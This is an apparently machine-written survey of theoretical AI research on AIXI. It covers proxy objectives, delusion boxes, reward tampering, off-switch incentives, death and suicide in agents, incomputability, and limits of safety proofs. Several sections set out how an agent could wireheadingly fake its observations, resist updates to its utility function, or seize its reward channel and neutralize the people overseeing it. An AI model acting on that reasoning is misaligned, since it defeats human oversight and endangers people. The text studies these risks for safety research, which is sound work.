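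In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players and not Thompson sampling. They supply the proof for known games that repeat forever. They also construct a version of Self-AIXI with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which fills a gap in the earlier work on that agent.

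An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the Bayesian players end up in one of two equilibria. They either cooperate forever and get 0.6 per round, or defect forever and get 0.2.

### Agents that recognize their own kind

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines reflective oracles with self-prediction. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each containing both the agent and its environment. The class of universes they consider includes all computable ones and satisfies the grain of truth condition even when several such agents interact.

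These agents can treat their own actions as evidence about what others will do. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both, so the universal prior assigns it a higher probability. Suppose an agent in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$. It expects $0.6q$ if it cooperates and $0.2q + (1-q)$ if it defects, so it cooperates if $q$ is above about 0.71.

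This way of choosing is evidential decision theory, which picks the action that the agent would consider the best news to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory, its main rival, recommends defecting even against an exact copy, because the choice does not cause the copy to do anything. Philosophers still disagree about which is right. The paper adopts the evidential view and proves that its agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is approximately optimal given its own beliefs about the universe and its place in it. These beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

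### How much the repairs cover

Wyeth and Hutter think that AIXI with a reflective oracle is an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to agents that are part of their worlds. Such an agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so the class of environments can include the agent itself and others like it. They think fairly small changes can fill the gaps in the original AIXI. Self-prediction may also handle some cases of hardware damage. For example, an agent that had learned to predict its own random button-pressing would value the hot room at 0.5 and stay in the cool one.

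Demski and Garrabrant doubt that repairs of this kind are enough. An agent with a reflective oracle still needs unlimited processing power, and it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real machine might know the correct laws of physics but be unable to work out what they imply for tomorrow. If it assigned probabilities to mathematical statements and updated them by Bayes' rule after each proof, its beliefs could swing wildly, because no computable set of such probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. The true hypothesis is then missing again, even though the physics is right. Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that relying on unlimited computation is a serious limitation, and say it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

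## Maximizing a utility function that is wrong

An agent with a perfect model of the world can still cause terrible outcomes if it maximizes the wrong utility function. A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected utility for every utility function that has a best policy, so this theorem cannot show that the agent's goal is good.

Suppose $u$ gives each history a number between 0 and 1 for how well it went for the people affected. An agent that maximizes $1-u$ prefers the histories that went worst for them, and the proof of Bayes-optimality applies to it unchanged. AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in an essay in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. A utility function contains information that the agent's beliefs do not, so for any agent that prefers one future to another, there could be an agent with the opposite preference.

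In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes being better at making decisions from making better decisions. Russell argues that AI researchers have concentrated on maximizing a given objective and have done little work on which objective to give. For example, a recommendation system that learns to predict clicks more accurately is better at making decisions, but its decisions may get worse if clicks are a poor guide to what is good for users.

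### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective omits some of what people value. The state of the world is a list of attributes, and people's true utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The robot receives a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes, and maximizes it.

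Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below 0.

| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
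|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best state for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best state for the proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot helps at first, but if it continues to the end, people are worse off than before it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two conditions, maximizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to or below any given level, however low. First, for every utility level $u$, the feasible states with a true utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough.

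The argument starts from the state with the highest proxy value among those with a true utility of at least $u$. Slightly lowering an attribute that the proxy omits frees resources to raise one that it counts. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state with a utility of at least $u$, so its utility must be below $u$. A robot that keeps improving the proxy will eventually reach a state with utility below $u$.

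A smaller example shows how quickly the loss can grow. Let true utility be $a+b$, let the resource limit be $e^a + e^b \le 2$, and let the proxy be $a$ alone. Both attributes start at 0, which gives the highest true utility the limit allows. The proxy can never exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. Raising it to 0.490 requires lowering $b$ to −1, for a true utility of about −0.5. Raising it to 0.690 requires lowering $b$ to −5, and raising it by another 0.003 requires lowering $b$ to −10. A weak optimizer that stopped at 0.490 would therefore do far less harm than a strong one that pushed the proxy close to its limit.

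If the limit were $a + b \le 10$, the first condition would fail. The robot could trade $b$ for $a$ one for one forever, and true utility would stay at 10. The model also assumes that every attribute uses up resources. In reality, some omitted attributes may increase the proxy, which would give a robot a reason to preserve them. For example, contented users may bring in more revenue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two remedies. If the robot can keep every omitted attribute constant, increasing a suitable proxy also increases true utility, but it is hard to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement up to a point if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The robot must also accept the updates, but an agent that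 maximizes a fixed utility function has a reason to resist any update that would lower its expected utility as measured by that function.

A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something that is only a means to an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a goal state has a large true reward $M$, an intermediate state has a reward of −1, and a common state has a reward of 0. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a long time in the common state. Suppose $M$ is 1,000 and the agent can reach the goal about once every 100 steps, for an average true reward of about 10 per step. If the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of $M/20$, or 50, then staying there forever earns more proxy reward than repeatedly reaching the goal, but the true reward is −1 per step.

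### The reward signal and what it stands for

AIXI receives its reward as part of each percept. Suppose AIXI controls a robot that tidies a room, and a supervisor types in a score between 0 and 1. The designers want a tidy room, but AIXI maximizes the scores, and it may be able to raise them without tidying if the robot can influence the supervisor or the keyboard. Russell considers this a basic flaw in the standard theory, which assumes that reward comes from outside the environment. But the supervisor is part of the same environment as the robot, and a score is only evidence about what the supervisor wants.

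Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. They compared four agents that resemble AIXI but have different utility functions:

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward over a fixed number of steps | Yes, to make every reward 1 |
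| Goal-seeker | Reaching, as soon as possible, a goal defined by its observations | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Predictor | Correct predictions of its observations | Yes, to make them predictable |
| Knowledge-seeker | Information about its environment | Not consistently |

The reinforcement learner uses the box once it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box existing, and possibly sooner, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. For $\bar r = 0.5$, this threshold is two thirds. The goal-seeker may need much less evidence. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so if reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, a probability above $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%, is enough.

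The knowledge-seeker does not use the box constantly, because observations it programmed itself give it no information about the world outside. It is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended, but its utility function gives no weight to human welfare either.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's program. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the reinforcement learner's own program is a simple one that always sets the reward to 0. With the box, the agent gets full reward exactly when its program is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive. They present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and few have rigorous proofs.

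### Would an advanced agent seize control of its reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that it would. They start from an ambiguity in what the tidying robot can learn from a high score. It could conclude that what counts is the supervisor's satisfaction with the room, or that what counts is the score sent. A high score for an untidy room would be evidence against the first hypothesis, but no observation can refute the second, because the reward always equals the score sent. The argument needs at least four premises to get from this ambiguity to a dangerous agent, and each is open to objection.

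1. **The agent takes the second hypothesis seriously.** AIXI does, as Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain. One hypothesis in its class is that reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. Since this is true, AIXI will probably come to believe it. A different agent might have a strong enough bias toward the intended goal to ignore the possibility.
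2. **The agent plans to maximize its future reward.** This is true of AIXI by definition. It may not be true of systems that people train with rewards, since training might instead produce a system with some other goal that happened to earn reward. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with the paper's lead author, takes up this objection.
3. **Some plan open to the agent would give it lasting control of the signal.** Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that this fails for an AI system with a restricted set of actions, but that internet access could open up many complex ones.
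4. **The agent can find such a plan and carry it out even if people resist.** The paper assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win. How advanced the agent must be is unclear.

If all four hold, the agent has a reason to do much more than press a key, because people might later take back control. To secure maximal reward for the rest of its life, it would have to neutralize them. Doing so is correct behaviour for a reward maximizer, and more accurate beliefs make it more likely.

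Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed an agent, BoMAI, that is an exception to premise 3. It works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. It has therefore received all of that reward before it can affect the outside world. The agent still has to learn this, and the proof that it eventually does depends on an extra assumption that they could only test empirically. BoMAI also relies on a human mentor to explore.

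In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose that an agent should judge future events by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing that function. The agent can still fake the function's inputs, for example with a delusion box.

Russell proposes making the human's actual preferences the objective and leaving the robot uncertain about them. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to its plan being worth 1 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.2. If the robot lets the human switch it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6, so it has a reason to keep its off switch working. The robot also gains nothing by corrupting its evidence about what the human wants. However, the advantage of deferring to the human depends on the human choosing well, and Russell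 acknowledges that people are irrational and inconsistent, so their actions do not always reflect their values.

### When the interaction can end

Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change an agent's behavior if the interaction never ends, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. If the interaction can end, the subtraction can lower the value of some policies more than others, and so change what the agent does.

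As with Solomonoff's prior, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because no algorithm can remove every program that stops producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They proved that every policy has the same value it would have if death were a state with a reward of 0 forever.

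If an agent values death at 0, death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Suppose continuing to live is worth 0.8 per step, so the agent continues. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −0.2 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die. Martin and colleagues proved both results for an agent that knows the true environment and has an action that would certainly end its life at once. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, but they add that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

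AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying, but it can never observe its own death. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of death. The chance of surviving 500 steps is then about 0.7%, whereas survival would be certain in an otherwise identical safe environment. An agent that survives 500 steps therefore raises its odds in favour of the safe environment about 150-fold, although the next step is as dangerous as the first. In the limit, AIXI becomes certain that it will survive the actions it actually takes, though it may still believe that other actions, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

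*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, questions whether the missing probability has much to do with death. A program that stops may just make no further predictions, in which case the agent doesn't know what comes next. For this interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter examine a rule that assigns the rest of the history the lowest value it could have.

The best action can depend on which of the two readings is used. In an example from the paper, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if stopping means death. If stopping means ignorance, it is worth 4/3, because the lowest possible reward in this example is 1 and so even the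 worst continuation gives 1 per step.

The readings agree for ordinary discounted reward if the lowest possible reward is 0. Under the worst-case rule, subtracting 1 from every reward no longer changes the agent's behaviour, because it also lowers the value of the worst continuation. However, Wyeth and Hutter note that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

The question arises because they extend AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function $u$ on histories. The agent maximizes

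$$V^\pi_{\xi,u} = \int u \, dP_{\xi^\pi}$$

which is the average utility over all histories, including those that end, weighted by their probability under the policy π and the mixture ξ. On the death reading, designers can choose the utility of each history that ends, so death need not count as 0. Continuity also keeps utility bounded, which avoids the infinite expectations that de Blanc found.

Part of the motivation for using a general utility function is the argument that a reward-maximizing AIXI would seek power whatever rewards people gave it. A general utility function removes the reward signal but still depends only on actions and percepts. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker had a utility function of this kind and still used the delusion box. Designers could assign low utility to histories in which the agent tampers with its observations, but they would need a rule that recognizes tampering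 from the history alone.

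## Incomputability and what carries over to real programs

No program can compute AIXI's actions, however much time and memory it has. Programs can approximate AIXI in several senses, but the theorems in the previous sections do not automatically hold for an approximation.

### Why no program computes AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is incomputable for every universal machine. Suppose some program computed AIXI's actions. We could then build an environment μ that runs this program and compares its output with the agent's actions. The reward is 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and 1 at every step after its first deviation.

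This μ would be computable, so it would have a positive weight $w(\mu)$ in AIXI's prior. Two of AIXI's estimates would then conflict, as in Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring. AIXI always gets 0 in μ, so its estimate of its own policy's value approaches 0, but it always values a deviation at $w(\mu)$ or more. Eventually it would value deviating more than following its own policy. This is impossible because AIXI always takes the action it values most, so the program cannot exist.

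The incomputability comes from the universal mixture. If μ is known, computable and certain to continue forever, and the discount weights are computable, a program can find a policy whose value is within any chosen ε of the optimal value. It only has to plan far enough ahead that the remaining rewards hardly matter.

### Computable in the limit

Under a weaker standard, a program may revise its answer as long as it eventually settles on the right one. Suppose we want to know whether some other program ever stops. We run it and display "no" until it stops, then switch to "yes". The display changes at most once and is eventually right. But if it still shows "no" after a billion steps, we can't tell whether it will change.

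An answer is computable in the limit if some program's successive guesses converge to it in this way. We can interrupt the program at any time and use its latest guess, which will be close to correct if the program has run for long enough. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives the standard proof that no general method can calculate how long that is. Such a method would tell us when to read the display above, and we could then decide, for any program, whether it stops, which is known to be impossible.

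Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be computable in the limit, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. AIXI can fail to meet even this standard, partly because of ties. If two actions have different values, a program's estimates of those values will eventually rank the better action higher and keep it there. But if the values are equal, the ranking may keep switching forever, so that the program never settles on an action.

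Accepting a slightly worse action solves this. For example, the program can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by a fixed margin. Once the estimates have nearly converged, every switch is a real improvement, so the switching ends. Small losses at each step add up, but with γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.0001 keeps the policy within 0.01 of optimal.

The other obstacle is Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite lifetime, which counts rewards only in futures where the percepts never stop. Under this definition, an action that gives a reward of 0.01 and then 0 forever is better than one that gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Even a program that can revise its answer endlessly cannot always determine whether a future goes on forever. Leike and Hutter therefore count every reward the agent receives. With that change, they proved that for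 every universal machine and every ε, some policy within ε of optimal is computable in the limit.

Their abstract states that exact AIXI is not computable in the limit. The proof covers the original definition with an infinite lifetime and specially constructed universal machines. In that case, it also shows that some near-optimal versions are not computable in the limit. For the revised definition, they proved that exact AIXI is incomputable, but not that it is incomputable in the limit. Wyeth and Hutter say only that it may be. They also point out that a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle has an interruptible algorithm.

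### AIXItl

Hutter proposed a computable variant called AIXItl, which does at least as well, by a certain measure, as any program of at most $l$ bits that takes at most $t$ steps of computation per action. Each candidate program $p$ outputs an action and an estimate $w^p$ of the reward it will collect from then on. Always picking the program with the highest estimate would be a mistake, because a useless program could output the maximum every time. AIXItl therefore considers only programs that provably never overestimate their value in the universal mixture:

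$$w^p(h) \le V_\xi^p(h) \quad \text{for every history } h$$

It works as follows:

1. Before its first action, it goes through every string of $l_P$ bits and keeps those that are valid proofs of this property for some program.
2. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs on the history for at most $t$ steps of computation. The estimate of any program that has not finished counts as 0.
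4. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

Each action takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$. There are about $10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits (12.5 bytes). At each step, running that many programs for a nanosecond each would take about 40 trillion years. The initial search takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, which is typically far longer because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

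Hutter's optimality theorem states that, after every history, AIXItl's estimate of its future reward is at least as high as that of any program within the limits on length, time and proof length. The theorem compares these estimates, not the rewards the programs actually receive. It also doesn't cover an excellent chess program if there is no short proof that the program never overestimates its future reward.

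A high estimate does not even guarantee AIXItl a high value in ξ, because AIXItl may switch programs. Suppose a program has a plan worth 0.8 and correctly outputs 0.8, but outputs 0 at the next step. This is permitted because 0 is never an overestimate. AIXItl may then abandon the plan by switching to a program that outputs 0.1. Hutter acknowledges a related problem, that one program may be unable to continue another's strategy, much as chess players find it hard to take over each other's games.

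Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that convergence depends on the strength of the proof system.

### A table of AIXI's actions

Computable policies can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved this in their paper on bad universal priors, using a lookup table. The table lists AIXI's action for every possible history of up to $k$ steps, and after that the policy repeats a single action. The policy is computable because the table is finite and a program can contain it. It earns the same rewards as AIXI for $k$ steps, so in every environment the two values at the start differ by at most $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 459$, the difference is less than 0.01.

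The proof shows that a suitable program exists but gives no way to find it. Even with only two possible percepts, the table needs about $10^{138}$ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and filling it in would require knowing AIXI's actions.

The guarantee also applies only at the start of the agent's life. From step 460 onward, the policy repeats its fixed action even if that action is terrible. For some universal machines, there is an ε such that no computable policy stays within ε of AIXI after every history.

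### An approximation that ran

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009; journal version 2011) built MC-AIXI-CTW, which they describe in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. The program replaces both of AIXI's incomputable or impractical parts.

It uses prediction suffix trees in place of all computable environments. Each tree predicts the next bit of the history from at most the last $D$ bits, and the prior favours small trees. There are 458,330 possible tree shapes for $D = 5$ and about $10^{181}$ for $D = 10$, but context tree weighting averages over all of them exactly, in time proportional to $D$ for each bit.

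AIXI's planning formula covers every possible future. With two actions and four percepts, there are about $10^{18}$ futures of 20 steps. MC-AIXI-CTW instead samples futures by repeatedly simulating them with its model. It favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried, and averages the results. When time runs out, it takes the action with the highest average. Veness and colleagues reported encouraging results in various environments, including random ones that the agent could only partly observe.

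The earlier bound, which compares a Bayesian agent's predictions with those of the best model in its class, applies to this program, with trees as the models. But if a reward depends on what the agent did a thousand steps earlier, a tree that uses only the last 100 bits may miss the connection, even though a short program could express it.

The guarantee for planning is weaker. As the number of simulations goes to infinity, the probability of choosing an action that is suboptimal, relative to the model and a fixed number of future steps, approaches zero. The actual program had time for only finitely many simulations, and Veness and colleagues note that its performance then depends heavily on the rule for choosing actions in the unexplored parts of a simulation. The program was therefore not provably Bayes-optimal even for its own mixture, and the theorem that AIXI is optimal for the universal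 mixture did not apply to it.

Later work, including Self-AIXI and AIQI, uses prediction for more of the task. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large neural network to predict internet-scale data approximates universal prediction with limited resources, and that adding explicit planning would follow AIXI's design. They call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and say that this theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. They also say that researchers still lack practical algorithms that scale.

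### The best program for a given machine

AIXI's formula ignores how long computations take. Hutter illustrates this with an encrypted message. Given the public key, AIXI needs almost no further data to read the message, because a short program can factor the key and decrypt it. That program may take longer to run than anyone can wait. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that the formula leaves out the benefit of doing a long computation once and reusing the result.

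In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that takes computation into account. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine has a higher expected value in the given tasks:

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, V(q, M, \nu)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $w(\nu)$ is the probability that the designer assigns to environment $\nu$, and $V(q, M, \nu)$ is the value of what happens when $M$ runs $q$ in $\nu$. This value depends on how long $q$ takes to compute, because the environment keeps changing while it runs. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it would take perhaps $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on time.

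Suppose a program must choose one of three methods for sorting a letter. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and a method that has not finished by then scores 0. The slowest method finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The middle one has an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the fastest 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the middle one is best. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest method would be best, at about 0.46.

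Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct the best program for simple problems like this. Some of these programs run several methods in sequence, so that a usable answer is ready if a letter arrives early. In their model of a mail sorter, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single method at the most productive speed.

For harder problems, a best program exists but may be impossible to find in practice. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess, but we can't identify it from the definition of optimality alone. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define asymptotic bounded optimality, which requires a program to do as well as any other program when it runs on a machine that is faster by some constant factor.

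This weaker standard allows more general constructions. Suppose a designer has the best program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, but doesn't know the actual deadline. A machine four times as fast can run them in order and finish one built for a deadline at least as long as the actual one. If the deadline is 5 seconds, the programs up to the 8-second one need 15 seconds on the original machine, and the faster machine can do 20 seconds' worth of that work in time. The overhead is a factor of 4, compared with $2^l$ for AIXItl, but the designer must already have a good program for each deadline.

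Bounded optimality removes the assumption of unlimited computation, but it still depends on the choice of a machine, a set of environments with probabilities, and a utility function. It does not make those choices any easier.

### Does AIXI help as a standard?

Veness and colleagues see AIXI as a principle that defines optimal behaviour when computation is unlimited, and that can guide the design of practical algorithms. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which engineers cannot immediately turn into a modern engine. They add that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and provably improve with more computation, although brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

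Like thermodynamics, the theory of AIXI sets an upper limit. An engineer can calculate an engine's maximum efficiency and measure how close a real engine comes to it, but nobody can do the same for an agent, because AIXI's score and the intelligence measure behind it are both incomputable.

Russell and Subramanian believe, but don't claim to have proved, that simple designs that would find the right action given unlimited time may be poor starting points for programs that must act in time.

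Even a program known to have a score close to AIXI's could fail in the actual world, μ, because μ may have little weight in the score. Suppose μ has a weight of 0.001, and AIXI gets full reward in μ while the program gets none. This failure adds only 0.001 to the difference between their scores, so the program's score can still be within 0.01 of AIXI's. The lookup table avoids this problem because it copies AIXI's actions. A program that stays within ε of optimal in ξ after every history would also do nearly as well as AIXI in μ once the evidence had raised μ's weight close to 1.

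Theorems about AIXI's failures don't automatically apply to real programs either. Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring assumes that AIXI always takes the action with the highest value under ξ. A program that sometimes picks a worse action because its search ended too soon may keep exploring by accident.

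## From a proof about choices to a claim about outcomes

Designers can sometimes prove, from a program's structure alone, that it always picks the action its own evaluation ranks highest. To prove that the program never causes some event in the world, such as a flood, they also need a model of everything it interacts with.

### Two theorems about a water tank

Consider a controller that fills a 1,000-litre tank. Every ten seconds it reads the water level, gives one score to opening the inlet valve and another to closing it, and takes the action with the higher score. Closing scores higher whenever the reading is 900 litres or more. The theorem about choices is that, for every history $h$,

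$$\pi(h) \in \arg\max_a Q(h,a)$$

where $Q$ is the program's own score. We can prove this by reading the code, which compares two numbers and returns the action with the larger one. The proof never mentions water. If a programmer had swapped the scores by mistake, so that the valve opened when the tank was full, the theorem would still hold.

The theorem about events is that the tank never overflows:

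$$P_\nu^\pi(\text{overflow}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \nu \in \mathcal{M}$$

To prove it, we need to know which environments belong in $\mathcal{M}$. Suppose that in all of them the sensor is wrong by at most 20 litres, water enters at no more than 5 litres per second, and the valve takes 4 seconds to close. In the worst case, the reading is just under 900 and the true level is just under 920. The valve stays open until the next reading, letting in at most 50 litres, and at most 20 more enter while it closes. The level stays below 990, so the tank never overflows.

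If a storm raises the inflow to 7 litres per second, the same sum comes to 1,018 litres and the tank can overflow. Both theorems are still true, because no environment in $\mathcal{M}$ has such a storm.

Some useful safety properties, such as never running two motors in opposite directions at once, concern only the program's outputs, so proving them requires no model of the world. But to prove that a program never damages other computers on the internet, we would need a description of the software on all of them, including flaws that nobody has found.

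AIXI's basic optimality theorem evaluates the agent's choices by their value in ξ. Convergence theorems and regret bounds do apply to the actual environment μ, but only if μ belongs to some assumed class.

### Rice's theorem

Some authors argue that proofs of safety are impossible in principle. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that if some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

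The argument is short when the property is safety. Suppose a checker could determine whether any program would ever run a certain harmful routine. Take a harmless program $p$ and write a new program that runs $p$ and then the harmful routine. The new program is unsafe if and only if $p$ eventually stops. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether $p$ stops, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

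Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this reasoning in a widely reported paper to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for all programs but still allows a proof about a particular one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had also assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its work, and CSER answered that engineers could build it not to.

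Rice's theorem also allows a checker that never approves an unsafe program, as long as it sometimes rejects a safe one. For example, the checker could approve a program only if it comes with a valid proof of safety. Designers would then have to write programs with the proof in mind.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the impossibility argument to systems that rewrite their own code. No algorithm can tell, for every system certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment (though the computation may be impractically long), but concludes that no AI system can be both fully general and certifiably safe over time.

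This conclusion is stronger than the theorems support, because they rule out only a method that works for every self-modifying system. A designer could still build a system that installs a change only if it comes with a proof that the change is safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. That seems right, but computability theory does not determine how large the sacrifice would be.

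### Chess programs and endgame tables

A simple chess program looks $d$ moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and evaluates the positions it reaches. The value of a position $s$ is

$$V_d(s) = \begin{cases} \text{eval}(s) & \text{if } d = 0 \text{ or the game is over} \\ \max_{s'} V_{d-1}(s') & \text{if the program is to move} \\ \min_{s'} V_{d-1}(s') & \text{if the opponent is to move} \end{cases}$$

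where $s'$ runs over the positions that one legal move can reach. We can prove that the program picks the best move by this measure, but not that it wins. Suppose it looks one move ahead and only counts pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9. It will capture a defended pawn with its queen, because this gains 1. The opponent then takes the queen, for a net loss of 8. A two-move search avoids this blunder but can fall for a longer trap in the same way.

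Practical programs use faster versions of this search, which are harder to get right. Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the result. Nipkow (2024) proved several variants of it correct in *Alpha-Beta Pruning Verified*, using a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. Many chess programs also store and reuse the values of positions they have already searched. A stored value may come from a deeper search, so the result may differ from $V_d$.

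In *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025) therefore needed a new definition of correctness. Roughly, a result is correct if it is consistent with the value of some game tree that includes every line to depth $d$ and may extend some of them further. They produced a machine-checked proof for a version of the algorithm that appears on Wikipedia. When they tried to verify another version, based on a published algorithm by Marsland, they got stuck on one case and used it to construct a counterexample.

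A program with this flaw could still beat a verified program with a poor evaluation. Wesselink and colleagues prove facts about the search but do not address the quality of the evaluation.

In endgames with few pieces, optimal choice does guarantee the result. An endgame tablebase lists the outcome of every position with certain pieces, assuming perfect play. A computer builds it backward:

1. It marks every position in which Black is checkmated as a win for White.
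2. It marks every position in which White can move to a marked position.
3. It marks every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to marked positions.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it finds no more. It does the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws.

A player who follows the table from a position marked as a win will beat any opponent. The table covers every legal reply, so it does not need to predict which one the opponent will choose. Tables now exist for all endings with up to seven pieces, about 424 trillion positions, and the most compact set takes up 18.4 terabytes. Chess from the starting position has far too many positions for this method.

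The table must also use the same rules as the game being played. Some tables ignore the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. They list forced wins that take more than 500 moves, and some of these would be draws in a tournament. Other tables take the rule into account. No table covers events outside the game, such as a power cut or an opponent tampering with the computer.

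### The argument, premise by premise

An argument from an optimality theorem to a good outcome could run as follows:

1. The theorem is correct, so an agent of the specified kind maximizes expected utility under its prior.
2. The running system implements that agent closely enough.
3. The true environment μ has adequate weight in the prior.
4. The agent can recover from the errors it makes while learning.
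5. The utility function matches what people want.
6. Therefore the outcome is good.

Only the correctness of the theorem is purely a matter of mathematics.

| Premise | Status | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is correct | Provable, and a computer can check the proof | The proof contains an error |
| The system implements the agent | Provable for some software, testable for hardware | No program computes AIXI, and an approximation may lose the guarantee |
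| μ has adequate weight | Assumed, though bad predictions count against it | The prior is dogmatic, or the class omits μ |
| Errors are recoverable | Provable in a model, assumed of the world | Exploration leads into a trap |
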